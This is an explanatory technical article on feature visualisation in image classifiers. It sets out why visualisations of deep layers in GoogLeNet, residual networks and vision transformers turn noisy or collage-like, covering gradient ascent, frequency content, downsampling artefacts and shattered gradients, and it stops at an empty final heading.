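# Why feature visualisations of deep layers become noisy and stop showing recognisable objects

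## What is feature visualisation?

Feature visualisation, often called activation maximisation, is a technique for finding out what a chosen part of a neural network responds to. A researcher starts with an image of random noise and runs an algorithm that adjusts the pixels until that part responds strongly. The finished image shows the pattern the part detects. In the middle layers of some image classifiers, the technique produces eyes, wheels and dog snouts. In the deepest layers, and in many newer networks, it tends to produce fine-grained noise or a jumble of fragments. This is surprising because the deepest layers feed most directly into the network's classification of the whole object.

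### Layers, channels and units

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and computes a score for each category in its training data. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the numbers below it. Much of the work on feature visualisation uses GoogLeNet, a 2014 classifier also known as InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes it as 22 layers deep, counting only layers with adjustable weights. It takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which the first layer turns into a grid of 112 × 112 positions with 64 numbers at each. Later layers shrink the grid and increase the number of values at each position, until the last module, 5b, has 7 × 7 positions with 1,024 numbers at each. An averaging step then reduces the grid to a single position, and a final linear layer computes 1,000 raw class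 scores, or logits, one for each category in the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs.

Each of those 1,024 numbers belongs to a channel, a single learned detector that the layer applies at every position of its grid. The value a channel outputs for a given image is its activation. "Unit" can mean one neuron (a channel at one position), a whole channel, or any other single quantity inside the network. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) displayed such channels live while a classifier processed images from a webcam. The classifier's fifth layer has 256 channels, each a 13 × 13 map, and channel 151 became active wherever a human, cat or lion face appeared. ImageNet has no category for faces, but the network learned to detect them, presumably because faces help to identify other things.

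A unit in an early layer depends on only a small patch of the image, which researchers call its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width:

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the width of the window that layer l reads, and sₗ is the number of positions the window moves at each step. Receptive fields grow quickly because the step sizes multiply. For GoogLeNet, the formula gives widths of 59 pixels in module 3a, 171 in 4a and 235 in 4b, the last of which is wider than the image. Pixels near the centre of the field affect the unit more because more paths connect them to it, but small receptive fields are still unlikely to be the reason the deepest visualisations don't show whole objects.

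### Gradient ascent on an image

Write f(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on image x. Feature visualisation then looks for

x* = argmax f(x),

the image on which the activation is highest. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, posed the problem in this form and added a condition, that the image's norm ‖x‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) stay fixed. Without some such limit, an algorithm can often raise the activation just by turning up the contrast.

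Nobody can try every image, so the search goes uphill in small steps:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run it through the network and read off the unit's activation (the forward pass).
3. Work backwards from the unit to the pixels to obtain the input gradient, which gives for each pixel how much a small change would raise the activation.
4. Add a small multiple of that gradient to the image: x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where η is the step size.
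5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation no longer rises much or after a set number of rounds.

Feature visualisation uses the same backward calculation as training, but adjusts the image instead of the weights. Erhan and colleagues also rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of their training examples.

If the unit is linear, we can calculate the best image exactly. A linear unit multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so f(x) = w · x. This equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the image and the weights as vectors. With ‖x‖ fixed at ρ, only the angle can vary, and the activation is largest at θ = 0. The best image is therefore x* = ρ w / ‖w‖, which is the unit's weights, rescaled. For example, if the image has two pixels, w = (3, 4) and ρ = 1, the best image is (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of 5, while the image (0, 1) gives an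 activation of 4. The gradient is w at every image, so each step moves the image in the same direction and the starting noise hardly matters. Because the best image is the rescaled weights, one can display a first-layer filter directly, as a small picture of an edge or a stroke.

Units lose this simplicity from the second layer onward. Erhan and colleagues write out the gradient for a second-layer unit f(x) = v · σ(Wx), where the rows of W are the first-layer filters, σ is an S-shaped function applied to each filter's output, and v holds the unit's weights. The gradient is a weighted sum of first-layer filters, in which filter i has the weight vᵢ σ′(wᵢ · x). This weight depends on x, so changing the image changes how much each filter contributes. A filter whose output is on the flat part of the S contributes almost nothing, even if vᵢ is large. GoogLeNet uses a function that sets negative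 values to zero, so a filter with a negative output drops out of the gradient. Each further layer makes the gradient depend on the image in more ways. There is no longer a formula for x*, and the unit's activation can have many local maxima. Which one the search reaches depends on where it starts and how it moves, so a different search method may produce a different picture for the same network and target.

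In the first experiments, Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for each unit in three-layer networks trained on either handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels or photographic patches of 12 × 12. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, but this was no longer true on patches of 20 × 20 pixels. They suspected that the method had worked because small images are simple to model. GoogLeNet's input has 150,528 values, compared with 400 in a 20 × 20 patch.

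### Choosing a target

The search maximises a single number, and the choice of number affects the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe the main options in *Feature Visualization*. Maximising a channel at one position produces a single copy of its pattern in the matching part of the image. Maximising the channel over all positions often repeats the pattern across the image, because each copy raises the total. Olah and colleagues made most of their images this way. The search can also maximise a whole layer, or a class output at the end of the network.

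The target can also be something that the network's designers did not build. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies the method to directions in activation space that correspond to human concepts such as "boat" or "cat", for both whole-image and segmentation labels. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to re-express a layer's activations as a few active features from a large set. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), the target is the predicted response of small regions of the human visual cortex, and volunteers then viewed some of the resulting images in a brain scanner.

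For class outputs, one must also choose whether to maximise the logit S_c or the probability P_c. The network computes probabilities from logits with the softmax function, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ), so P_c can rise simply because the logits of other classes fall. For example, if there are three classes, each with a logit of 2, each has a probability of one third. An image that lowers the other two logits to −3 raises the first class's probability to about 99%, although the evidence for that class has not changed. The gradient of P_c points along ∂S_c/∂x − Σₖ Pₖ ∂Sₖ/∂x, and because of the second term, following it also tends to remove evidence for other classes that currently have high probabilities.

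Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this reason for maximising logits. They also tried maximising probabilities, but the resulting images were "not visually prominent". Olah and colleagues also got better results with logits, but they suggest another possible explanation, that the softmax function is harder to optimise through. They tried a form that is mathematically equivalent to maximising the probability and usually easier to optimise, and it did not help. This is some evidence against the softmax explanation, but it is not conclusive.

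Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that an image which maximises the logit for "hartebeest" will probably also produce a high logit for "impala", because the two antelopes look alike. This is a reason to maximise probabilities instead when the goal is to find what distinguishes one class from others. Olah and colleagues report that probabilities work well once a strong generative model keeps the image realistic.

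### Early history, and why not just search photographs

Erhan and colleagues worked with networks trained on unlabelled images. Two years later, *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) reported a neuron that responded to faces, and the image that maximised its response under a fixed norm looked like a face. Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet classifiers. They started from a blank image and maximised the class logit minus a penalty, λ‖x‖², which kept pixel values small. (For a linear unit, the maximising image is w / 2λ, which is again the weights rescaled.) Their images show recognisable traces of a class, with several views of the object mixed into one frame.

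Feature visualisation reached the wider public in June 2015, when *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) presented images that a network had turned into swarms of animals and pagodas. The post also describes generating an image of a banana from noise. Mordvintsev and colleagues write that this does not work very well by itself, but does work when neighbouring pixels are required to be correlated, as they are in photographs. A built-in preference of this kind is called an image prior. Olah and colleagues (2017) combined a rescaled representation of the image with small random shifts, rotations and changes of size, and this became the standard method.

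Generating images by optimisation has advantages over searching a large photo collection for the pictures that activate a unit most. Nguyen and colleagues note that the search is slow, that the collection may lack the most informative images, and that it is hard to summarise many examples in one description. They also note that a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show which of the two the unit responds to. Optimisation helps most with this last problem, because it starts from noise and adds mainly what raises the activation. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images of dumbbells, the images included muscular arms. Photographs of weightlifters could not have shown whether the arms mattered to the network.

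Yosinski and colleagues describe a subtler case, a channel that responds to both dogs' faces and flowers. The nine training images that activate it most strongly all show dogs' faces, and only the optimised images hint at the flowers. Dataset search still has a large advantage, because it uses real pictures and shows how the unit responds to varied inputs at every level of activation, whereas optimisation usually produces one extreme example.

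### Spatial frequency, magnitude and phase

The Fourier transform helps describe precisely what is wrong with a noisy visualisation because it separates the coarse patterns in an image from the fine ones. It rewrites any image as a sum of gratings, which are patterns of smooth light and dark stripes. Each grating has an orientation and a spatial frequency, which is the number of times its stripes repeat across the picture. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest vertical stripes alternate at every pixel and repeat 112 times. Each grating also has a magnitude (how strong its contrast is) and a phase (where its stripes fall). Sliding the whole picture sideways changes only the phases (Brown University lecture slides, 2017).

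Natural photographs have similar magnitudes at each frequency. Magnitude falls roughly in inverse proportion to frequency, as Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006) summarise in *Phase noise and the classification of natural images*. A grating that repeats 100 times across a photograph therefore has about a tenth of the magnitude of one that repeats 10 times, and about a hundredth of the energy, because energy is proportional to the square of magnitude. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, averaged the magnitudes of the ImageNet training images and also found little magnitude at high frequencies.

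Photographs differ from one another mostly in phase. When researchers combine the magnitudes of one picture with the phases of a second, the hybrid looks like the second. Edges exist only where gratings of many frequencies line up, so scrambling the phases destroys the edges. People can still recognise objects despite a good deal of phase disorder. Wichmann and colleagues flashed pairs of photographs for a twentieth of a second and asked observers which one contained an animal. Observers chose correctly at least three times in four, even with random phase shifts of up to 120° in either direction.

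High-frequency patterns such as speckle, fine stripes and checkerboards make up very little of an ordinary photograph. The objective x* = argmax f(x) does not exclude them, however, and networks can be very sensitive to small, unnatural changes in an image. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network respond wrongly. Nguyen and colleagues cite a case in which a network labelled a slightly altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich".

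Gradient ascent from noise can produce an image that still looks like noise. Nguyen and colleagues maximised the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the early ImageNet classifier AlexNet, without any image prior. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like coloured static.

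## What goes wrong in the deepest layers, and in which networks?

When people complain that deep visualisations are noisy, they may mean any of three things:

- With nothing to restrain the search, high-frequency patterns fill the image, whether or not the target is deep in the network.
- In the last modules of GoogLeNet, the standard recipe (the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues) produces collages, in which one can make out fragments of things but no coherent object.
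- In many newer and deeper networks, high-frequency patterns return even with the standard recipe.

These problems may have different causes. A collage can be sharp and free of speckle, so removing all the speckle from an image could still leave a collage. The evidence also comes from different networks. The most complete layer-by-layer record is of GoogLeNet, while later complaints are mostly about residual networks (convolutional networks in which each block adds its output to its input) and vision transformers (which split the picture into patches and relate them by attention).

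### High-frequency patterns when nothing restrains the search

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues treat high-frequency patterns as the normal result of maximising a unit's activation without an image prior, and do not single out deep layers. The first layer, whose units are linear, is an exception. Carefully tuning the step size does not remove the patterns. If the optimisation runs long enough, some of what the unit detects tends to appear, but the high-frequency patterns still dominate the image.

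Researchers still run into this. *Probing the Probes*, from late 2025, reports that simply maximising the match to a concept often produced high-frequency artefacts like those in adversarial examples. Adding random transformations produced images that were still hard to interpret but contained exaggerated features of the target concepts.

The standard recipe's rescaled representation is a set of gratings in which coarse ones change faster than fine ones. Before each step, the recipe also randomly shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A fine pattern that excites the unit only in one exact position therefore gains little on average over the 2,560 steps. Olah and colleagues found that each measure reduces high-frequency patterns and that combining them works better.

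### GoogLeNet from 3a to 5b

Olah and colleagues made an image for every channel of GoogLeNet from module 3a to module 5b. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes a rise and then a fall:

| Module | What the images show |
|---|---|
| 3a | Textures |
| 3b | More complex textures, still very local |
| 4a | The first parts of objects, such as dog eyes, along with bookshelves and rivets |
| 4b | Billiard balls; trees in front of sky and ground |
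| 4c | Wheels, palm trees, houses, dogs on leashes |
| 4d | Dog snouts, snake heads, primates |
| 4e | Turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros |
| 5a | Candles, balls, brass instruments and traffic lights, in images that are harder to interpret |
| 5b | "mostly nonsensical collages" |

The images in 3a look tiled because receptive fields are still small and the optimisation target covers every position. The images become much more complex at 4a, and by 4c they are so intricate that it is often more helpful to optimise for a single position than for the whole channel. Olah and colleagues recommend 4c as probably the most rewarding layer to explore, so the best images come from the middle of the network. From 4d on, some channels respond to several unrelated things. Others respond to things that only look alike, such as sombreros and satellite dishes.

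The images quickly become harder to read from 5a onwards, although the subjects in 5a are often still quite specific. In 5b one can sometimes identify a subject, but usually only with the help of several varied visualisations and photographs that activate the channel. Olah and colleagues add that units in 5b no longer seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas. A muddled image isn't enough to establish this, because a unit could have a clear subject that the visualisation doesn't show, as some units in 5a do.

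These descriptions are the impressions of the people who made the images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether such images help people predict what a GoogLeNet channel responds to (*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, 2020). Participants saw synthetic images made with the standard recipe, some that strongly raise a channel's activation and some that strongly lower it, then chose which of two photographs activates the channel more. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When photographs replaced the synthetic images, they were right 92% of the time.

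Accuracy was reasonably high across most layers, which suggests that the images did not become useless towards the end. Channels that people found difficult tended to have very varied images, or patterns that match no human concept. Even so, Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had picked the right photograph. An image can evidently help viewers who cannot name anything in it, perhaps through its colours and textures.

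The test was easy, however, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a similar test on two versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network. When they replaced the most extreme photographs with slightly less extreme ones, accuracy with synthetic images fell close to chance.

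### Recognisable objects return in the class logits

Class logits can show recognisable objects even though the network computes them after 5b, so the loss of recognisable objects does not simply grow with depth. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, obtained recognisable ladybirds, monarch butterflies and pineapples from the logits of InceptionV3, a successor of GoogLeNet. They also did so with MobileNet, a much smaller classifier, although its images tend to repeat the same insect several times.

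The last steps of GoogLeNet suggest how a class can be easier to draw than the channels beneath it. Write āₖ for the average of channel k of module 5b over all its positions. The logit of class c is

S_c = b_c + Σₖ W_ck āₖ,

where W_ck and b_c are the weights and the constant of the final layer. Its input gradient is therefore

∂S_c/∂x = Σₖ W_ck ∂āₖ/∂x.

The logit's gradient is a weighted sum of the same channel gradients that lead to collages when followed one at a time. Suppose that ten channels respond to pineapples and that each also responds to a different second subject. In the sum, all ten channels push the image towards a pineapple, while only one pushes it towards each of the other subjects. If this explanation is right, 5b contains information about whole objects but spreads it over many channels. The logit also depends only on each channel's average over positions, so a second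 pineapple elsewhere in the image can raise it further, which may be why class visualisations so often repeat their subject.

The argument shows only that a logit image can be clear even when the visualisations one step earlier are collages. The comparison is loose because the collages come from GoogLeNet and the ladybird images come from other networks.

### High-frequency patterns return in newer networks

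Fel and colleagues report that the standard method fails on modern architectures, including the residual network ResNet50V2 and vision transformers, no matter how many random transformations one applies. They say deeper networks generally need more and larger transformations, but these stop helping beyond some point.

Fel and colleagues measured the frequency content of visualisations from a vision transformer. They made ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the class logit as the target, and averaged the magnitude of each frequency over all the images. The visualisations had far more energy at high frequencies than the ImageNet training photographs, averaged the same way. The researchers did not see this effect in two older networks, LeNet and VGG.

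This measurement is better evidence than a few striking pictures because it covers every class. But averaging the magnitudes discards the phases, so the result cannot distinguish speckle from an excess of sharp edges. The measurement also applies only to logits, not to the hidden layers below them. A vision transformer differs from VGG in much more than depth, so comparing them cannot show that depth is responsible.

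Fel and colleagues nevertheless suggest a reason that involves depth. The standard recipe writes the image as

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where z holds the adjustable strengths of the gratings, F⁻¹ turns gratings into pixels, and ⊙ multiplies each strength by a fixed weight from w. The weights are large for low frequencies and small for high ones. Fel and colleagues conjecture that this fixed boost to low frequencies no longer works in very deep models, so that high frequencies eventually come through and pollute the image.

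A short calculation shows what the boost can and cannot do. Let gₖ be the strength of frequency k in the input gradient. In plain gradient ascent on z, the weight enters twice, once in the gradient with respect to z and once when z becomes an image. Each step therefore changes frequency k of the image by

η wₖ² gₖ.

If wₖ is 1/k, to match how magnitudes fall in photographs, then with equal gradients a grating that repeats 100 times across the picture changes 100 times more slowly than one that repeats 10 times. This factor is fixed, so if a network's gradient were 1,000 times stronger at the finer grating, the finer grating would still grow ten times faster.

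In practice the recipe uses Adam, an optimiser that largely evens out step sizes across coordinates, so the handicap in this example is nearer 10 than 100. The strength of the gradient also matters less than whether it keeps pointing the same way from step to step. *Feature Visualization* similarly notes that the rescaling resists high frequencies but still lets them form when the gradient pushes consistently towards them. For the conjecture to hold, deeper networks would therefore need stronger or more consistent gradients at high frequencies. Fel and colleagues did not test this by varying the boost or by comparing otherwise similar networks of different depths.

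Visualisations of vision transformers contain a lot of fine detail, but Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* that the predictions of these networks depended far less on high-frequency information than those of convolutional networks. Both results can be true because a photograph contains little high-frequency energy, whereas an optimiser can add as much as the visualisation method allows. Excess high frequencies in a visualisation are therefore a poor guide to what the network uses on ordinary images.

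### Conflicting reports on residual networks and transformers

Zhu and Cangelosi report better results for ResNet50V2, one of the networks on which Fel and colleagues say the standard recipe fails. They visualised four networks, using random transformations and 1,000 steps per image. They describe coherent shapes and meaningful parts of objects in the deep layers of ResNet50V2, with more global coherence than in MobileNet, and sharply segmented logit images. Logit images from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, were more abstract and diffuse, without clear boundaries, but still showed the colours and textures of the ladybird, butterfly and pineapple.

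Zhu and Cangelosi judged their results by eye. They didn't use independent viewers or measure frequencies, so their disagreement with Fel and colleagues may partly be about what counts as success. Ladybirds, monarch butterflies and pineapples also have unusually distinctive colours and textures. A viewer who knows that the target is "ladybird" will readily accept red and black spots, but a viewer who doesn't might not think of a ladybird.

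Their results do not settle the question of the low-frequency boost either. Their published formula for the image is x = F⁻¹(z), with no frequency weights. Apart from a constant factor, the Fourier transform is then a rotation of the coordinates, so plain gradient ascent follows the same path as it would in pixels. Either the random transformations kept the images readable, or the experiments used a further adjustment that the formula leaves out.

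Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that larger models tend to have more abstract representations, which are harder to visualise. ViT-B/16 has about 86 million parameters, compared with 25.6 million for ResNet50V2 and 4.2 million for MobileNet. But it is also the only transformer of the four models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture. They show only its hidden layers 1 to 5, where the images go from fine dots and stripes to more complex patterns, so they provide no evidence about its deepest hidden layers.

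The most optimistic report on the deepest layers comes from Ghiasi and colleagues, who used a method adapted to vision transformers and found that features progress from abstract patterns in early layers to concrete objects in late ones, much as in convolutional networks. Zimmermann and colleagues accept that the images look intelligible but object that the method adds large-scale noise to the image, which in their view amounts to a random search for images that activate the unit. When they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible. They also failed to get coherent images from transformers with the standard method, and they left transformers out of their test of synthetic images.

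Fel and colleagues tested the standard recipe with 174 participants, using the output units for 19 classes in VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. In each trial, participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part hidden, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. Those who had seen standard-recipe images did not do significantly better than those who had seen no visualisations.

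Participants found the transformer the hardest network to predict. Their odds of answering correctly were about 1.6 times as high for ResNet50, and 1.4 times as high for VGG16, as for the transformer. ResNet50 has about three times as many layers as VGG16 but was no harder to predict, which is some evidence that depth alone is not the explanation. These comparisons pool all participants, including those who saw no visualisations, so some of the transformer's disadvantage may come from how it responds to photographs rather than from poor visualisations.

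Poorly chosen settings could also explain part of the problem, since researchers developed the method largely on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues found that two settings chosen for GoogLeNet did not work well on other networks: the number of optimisation steps, and the weight of a term that makes images of the same unit differ. Sometimes even two units in the same layer needed different values, so Zimmermann and colleagues chose both settings separately for each unit. They also required the images to activate the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset.

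Even after this tuning, none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. People's accuracy with synthetic images tended to be lower for networks that were better classifiers, although most differences between individual networks were not statistically significant. Poor choices of these two settings therefore probably don't explain the whole problem. Zimmermann and colleagues did not revisit every part of the method, so a different frequency scaling might still have helped.

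Reports on newer networks also differ in the defects they describe. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) mainly criticise repetitive patterns in the images that the standard recipe produces from residual networks and large vision transformers. Repetition concerns layout, and an image can be very repetitive without having too much fine detail.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) still often saw high-frequency artefacts when they visualised 100 features from an inner layer of a convolutional version of DINOv3, an image model released in 2025. They extracted the features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder and visualised them with MACO, a newer method by Fel and colleagues that fixes each frequency's magnitude at the average for photographs. Four human raters gave the images an average of 1.92 on a scale from 1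 to 4, where higher scores mean a clearer shared subject.

MACO limits how much high-frequency energy an image can contain, so these artefacts probably have more to do with phase. A normal amount of fine detail can still look like noise if it doesn't line up into edges.

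## Do pooling and strided layers put high-frequency patterns in the gradient?

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand why high-frequency patterns form, but they name downsampling as an important part of the cause. Image classifiers downsample, or shrink their grids, mainly through strided convolutions, which move their window by more than one position at a time, and pooling layers, which replace each small block of values with its maximum or average. The gradient travels from a unit back to the pixels through all of these layers, going from coarse grids to finer ones, and may pick up fine patterns that have little to do with what the unit detects.

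### Backwards through a strided convolution

In the forward pass, each output of a convolution is a weighted sum of the inputs in its window. The backward pass multiplies each output's gradient by the same weights and adds the results to the inputs in that window. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, compare this to painting, with every point of the small grid painting a square on the larger one. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) writes the step as

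∇h = Wᵀ ⊛ ↑ₛ(∇y),

where h is the layer's input, y is its output and s is the stride. The operation ↑ₛ puts s − 1 zeros between neighbouring gradient values, and Wᵀ ⊛ then spreads the result out with the layer's own weights. Even a perfectly smooth gradient on the coarse grid becomes a set of isolated spikes on the fine one, and the weights may not fill the gaps evenly.

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a 2 × 2 kernel with weights (1, 1; 1, −1) moves across a 16 × 16 image two pixels at a time, and all the outputs are added up. The windows do not overlap, so only one weight multiplies each pixel, and that weight is the pixel's gradient. The gradient is therefore 64 copies of the kernel, with one pixel of opposite sign in every 2 × 2 block. If the kernel moved one pixel at a time, all four weights would multiply every pixel away from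 the edge, and these pixels would all have the same gradient, 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

Any repeating 2 × 2 tile is a sum of a flat grey, vertical stripes, horizontal stripes and a checkerboard. For this kernel, all four have magnitude 0.5. Three quarters of the gradient's energy is therefore in patterns that alternate at every pixel, which is the highest frequency the grid can represent.

Overlapping windows can cause similar patterns even when all the weights are equal. If the window is three positions wide and moves two positions at a time, some positions fall inside two windows and their neighbours inside only one. In two dimensions the imbalance is squared, so some positions get four times as many contributions as others. Odena and colleagues point out that the output then depends much more on some pixels than on others "for no good reason".

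### Pooling and skipped positions

A 2 × 2 max pooling layer passes on the largest of four values. A small change to any of the other three has no effect, so the whole gradient goes to one of the four positions. If a gradient of 8 arrives at the block, max pooling turns it into, say, (0, 8; 0, 0), while average pooling turns it into (2, 2; 2, 2). Both results have the same average, so max pooling produces the gradient of average pooling plus fine patterns.

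The position of the largest value in each block depends on the image, so these gradient patterns are less regular than a checkerboard. Odena and colleagues believe they explain the disorganised high-frequency patterns in images made with DeepDream, the technique behind the animal and pagoda pictures of 2015.

A 1 × 1 convolution with stride 2 is an extreme case, because it uses only one position in four and passes no gradient to the rest. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, note that the ResNet34 and ResNet50 they used both contain such layers. In many versions of these networks, a parallel branch with a wider kernel still covers the skipped positions, so these get a weaker gradient rather than none.

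### What happens over many layers

GoogLeNet halves the width and height of its grid five times, from 224 positions to 7. If every halving were a 2 × 2 max pooling with nothing in between, each of the 49 final positions would send its gradient to a single pixel, and only 49 of the image's 50,176 pixels would receive any. The convolutions between the halvings prevent this, because a 3 × 3 kernel spreads the gradient at one position over nine positions.

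Odena and colleagues found that layers with a stride of 1 damp high-frequency patterns quite effectively but do not remove them completely. Several upsampling steps in a row often make the patterns worse and leave them at several scales. The learned weights also matter, because a kernel that averages neighbouring positions removes an alternating pattern, while one that subtracts them strengthens it.

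The scale of each pattern depends on where it arises. GoogLeNet's last halving, from 14 positions to 7, can add a pattern that repeats every two positions of the 14-wide grid, or every 32 pixels of the image. The earlier halvings add patterns that repeat every 16, 8, 4 and 2 pixels. The finest patterns therefore come from the first layers, which the gradient of nearly every unit passes through. Depth makes the gradient messier by adding coarser patterns, but there is no reason to expect from this that pixel-level speckle would be much worse for a unit in 5b than for one in 3a.

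### Measurements in trained and untrained networks

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured these patterns in saliency maps, which show how much each pixel of a photograph matters to a network's output. They took the Fourier transform of each map, averaged the magnitudes over 1,000 images and all orientations, and fitted a straight line to magnitude against frequency. They call its steepness the power/frequency slope. The flatter this downward slope, the more fine detail the maps contain.

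Muzellec and colleagues then followed the gradient back through a ResNet50, layer by layer. The slope jumped towards zero at each max pooling step between blocks and stayed fairly stable within blocks. The jumps alone are weak evidence, because the grid changes size at the same points. They also warn that slopes from different blocks are not comparable.

Comparing different networks at the same layer avoids this problem. An untrained ResNet50 had much the same profile as the trained one, so the patterns come from the architecture, not from training. A version that used average pooling instead of max pooling, and also replaced the strided convolutions, had much less high-frequency content and fainter checkerboards, though some excess remained at the very highest frequencies. Because this version changed both the pooling and the strided convolutions, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

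The results for VGG16 are easier to interpret because its convolutions all have a stride of 1 and pooling does all the downsampling. Within each block, the convolutions gradually smoothed the gradient, and the next max pooling step made it rough again. With average pooling, the pooling steps left less high-frequency content than the convolutions did. Muzellec and colleagues also varied the stride of max pooling. A stride of 1 added less high-frequency content than a stride of 2, while a stride of 4 added no more than a stride of 2. Skipping positions therefore matters, in addition to keeping only the largest value in each window.

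These experiments show that downsampling roughens the gradient, but not that it causes most of the roughness. *Smooth Deep Saliency* gives a rough idea of how much strided convolutions contribute. Herdt and colleagues averaged four copies of the gradient at each strided layer, shifted by up to one position in each direction, so that every position received a share of every weight. This removed the checkerboards. Total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring positions, fell by 13% in ResNet50 and by 19% to 27% in the three other networks they tested. Averaging shifted copies also blurs the gradient slightly, so stride may account for only part of this reduction.

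Most of the roughness therefore came from something else. Not all of it is necessarily noise, since total variation also counts real edges, and these measurements come from hidden layers rather than the pixels.

### Is the high-frequency part of the gradient just noise?

Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the fine patterns carry information. The gradient predicts how a small change ε to the image will alter the output:

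f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x).

Muzellec and colleagues removed high frequencies from the gradient, in some cases leaving only the very lowest, and checked how much worse the prediction became. The filtered gradients did almost as well as the full gradient, while shuffled gradients, random noise and zeros did much worse. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative and can be treated as noise.

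This is a reasonable conclusion for saliency maps, but it does not carry over to feature visualisation, which moves the image along the gradient itself. Split the gradient into a low-frequency part g_low and a high-frequency part g_high. Gratings of different frequencies are at right angles to one another as vectors, so a small step η∇f raises the activation by about

η‖∇f‖² = η‖g_low‖² + η‖g_high‖².

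If most of the gradient's energy is at high frequencies, most of the immediate gain from following it comes from those frequencies too. In the 2 × 2 example, a filter that kept only the flat part would lose three quarters of the gain. A component of the gradient can be very useful to an optimiser even if it is nearly irrelevant to the changes that Muzellec and colleagues tried.

### Shattered gradients

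Another explanation does not depend on downsampling. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how much a network's gradient changes from one input to another. They built networks with a single number as input, a single number as output, and 200 rectifier units (which set negative values to zero) in each hidden layer. They gave each network random weights and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs.

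With one hidden layer, the gradient changed like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and the gradients at neighbouring inputs were almost unrelated.

A gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every unit on it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the units in a layer and that two different inputs both activate a quarter of them. A unit that is active for one input therefore has an even chance of being active for the other. Of the paths active for one input, only one in 2^L is also active for the other after L layers, so the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L. For ten layers this is about 0.001.

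Residual networks slow the decay because their skip connections let the gradient bypass units that switch off. With batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, the correlation falls only as 1/(β√L), where β scales what each block adds. With 100 layers, the correlation is about 0.1 for β = 1 and 0.7 for β = 0.1. Balduzzi and colleagues saw the same contrast in convolutional networks of up to 50 layers on small photographs.

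"White noise" here describes how the gradient varies across inputs, not across pixels. A gradient could be smooth as a picture and still change completely from one image to the next. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies. The derivative of sin(ωx) is ω cos(ωx), so rapid oscillations are amplified most. But these are oscillations in the network's output as pixel values change, and they need not correspond to fine stripes in the image.

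Shattering could still harm feature visualisation by making the steps partly cancel. If the gradient points in an unrelated direction after each step, 100 steps move the image only about 10 steps' length from where it started, so a coherent object would be slow to form. A checkerboard from a strided layer can instead build up from step to step, because the grid of skipped positions stays in the same place.

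The theory also applies only to networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, but it does not disappear. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes sharp changes in the gradient between images that people cannot tell apart, and handles them by averaging about 50 maps from slightly noisy copies of the image. But the predicted ranking of networks looks wrong. A plain 16-layer network should have far more disordered gradients than a 50-layer residual one, yet Fel and colleagues report that the standard recipe fails on the residual network.

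### From the gradient to the finished image

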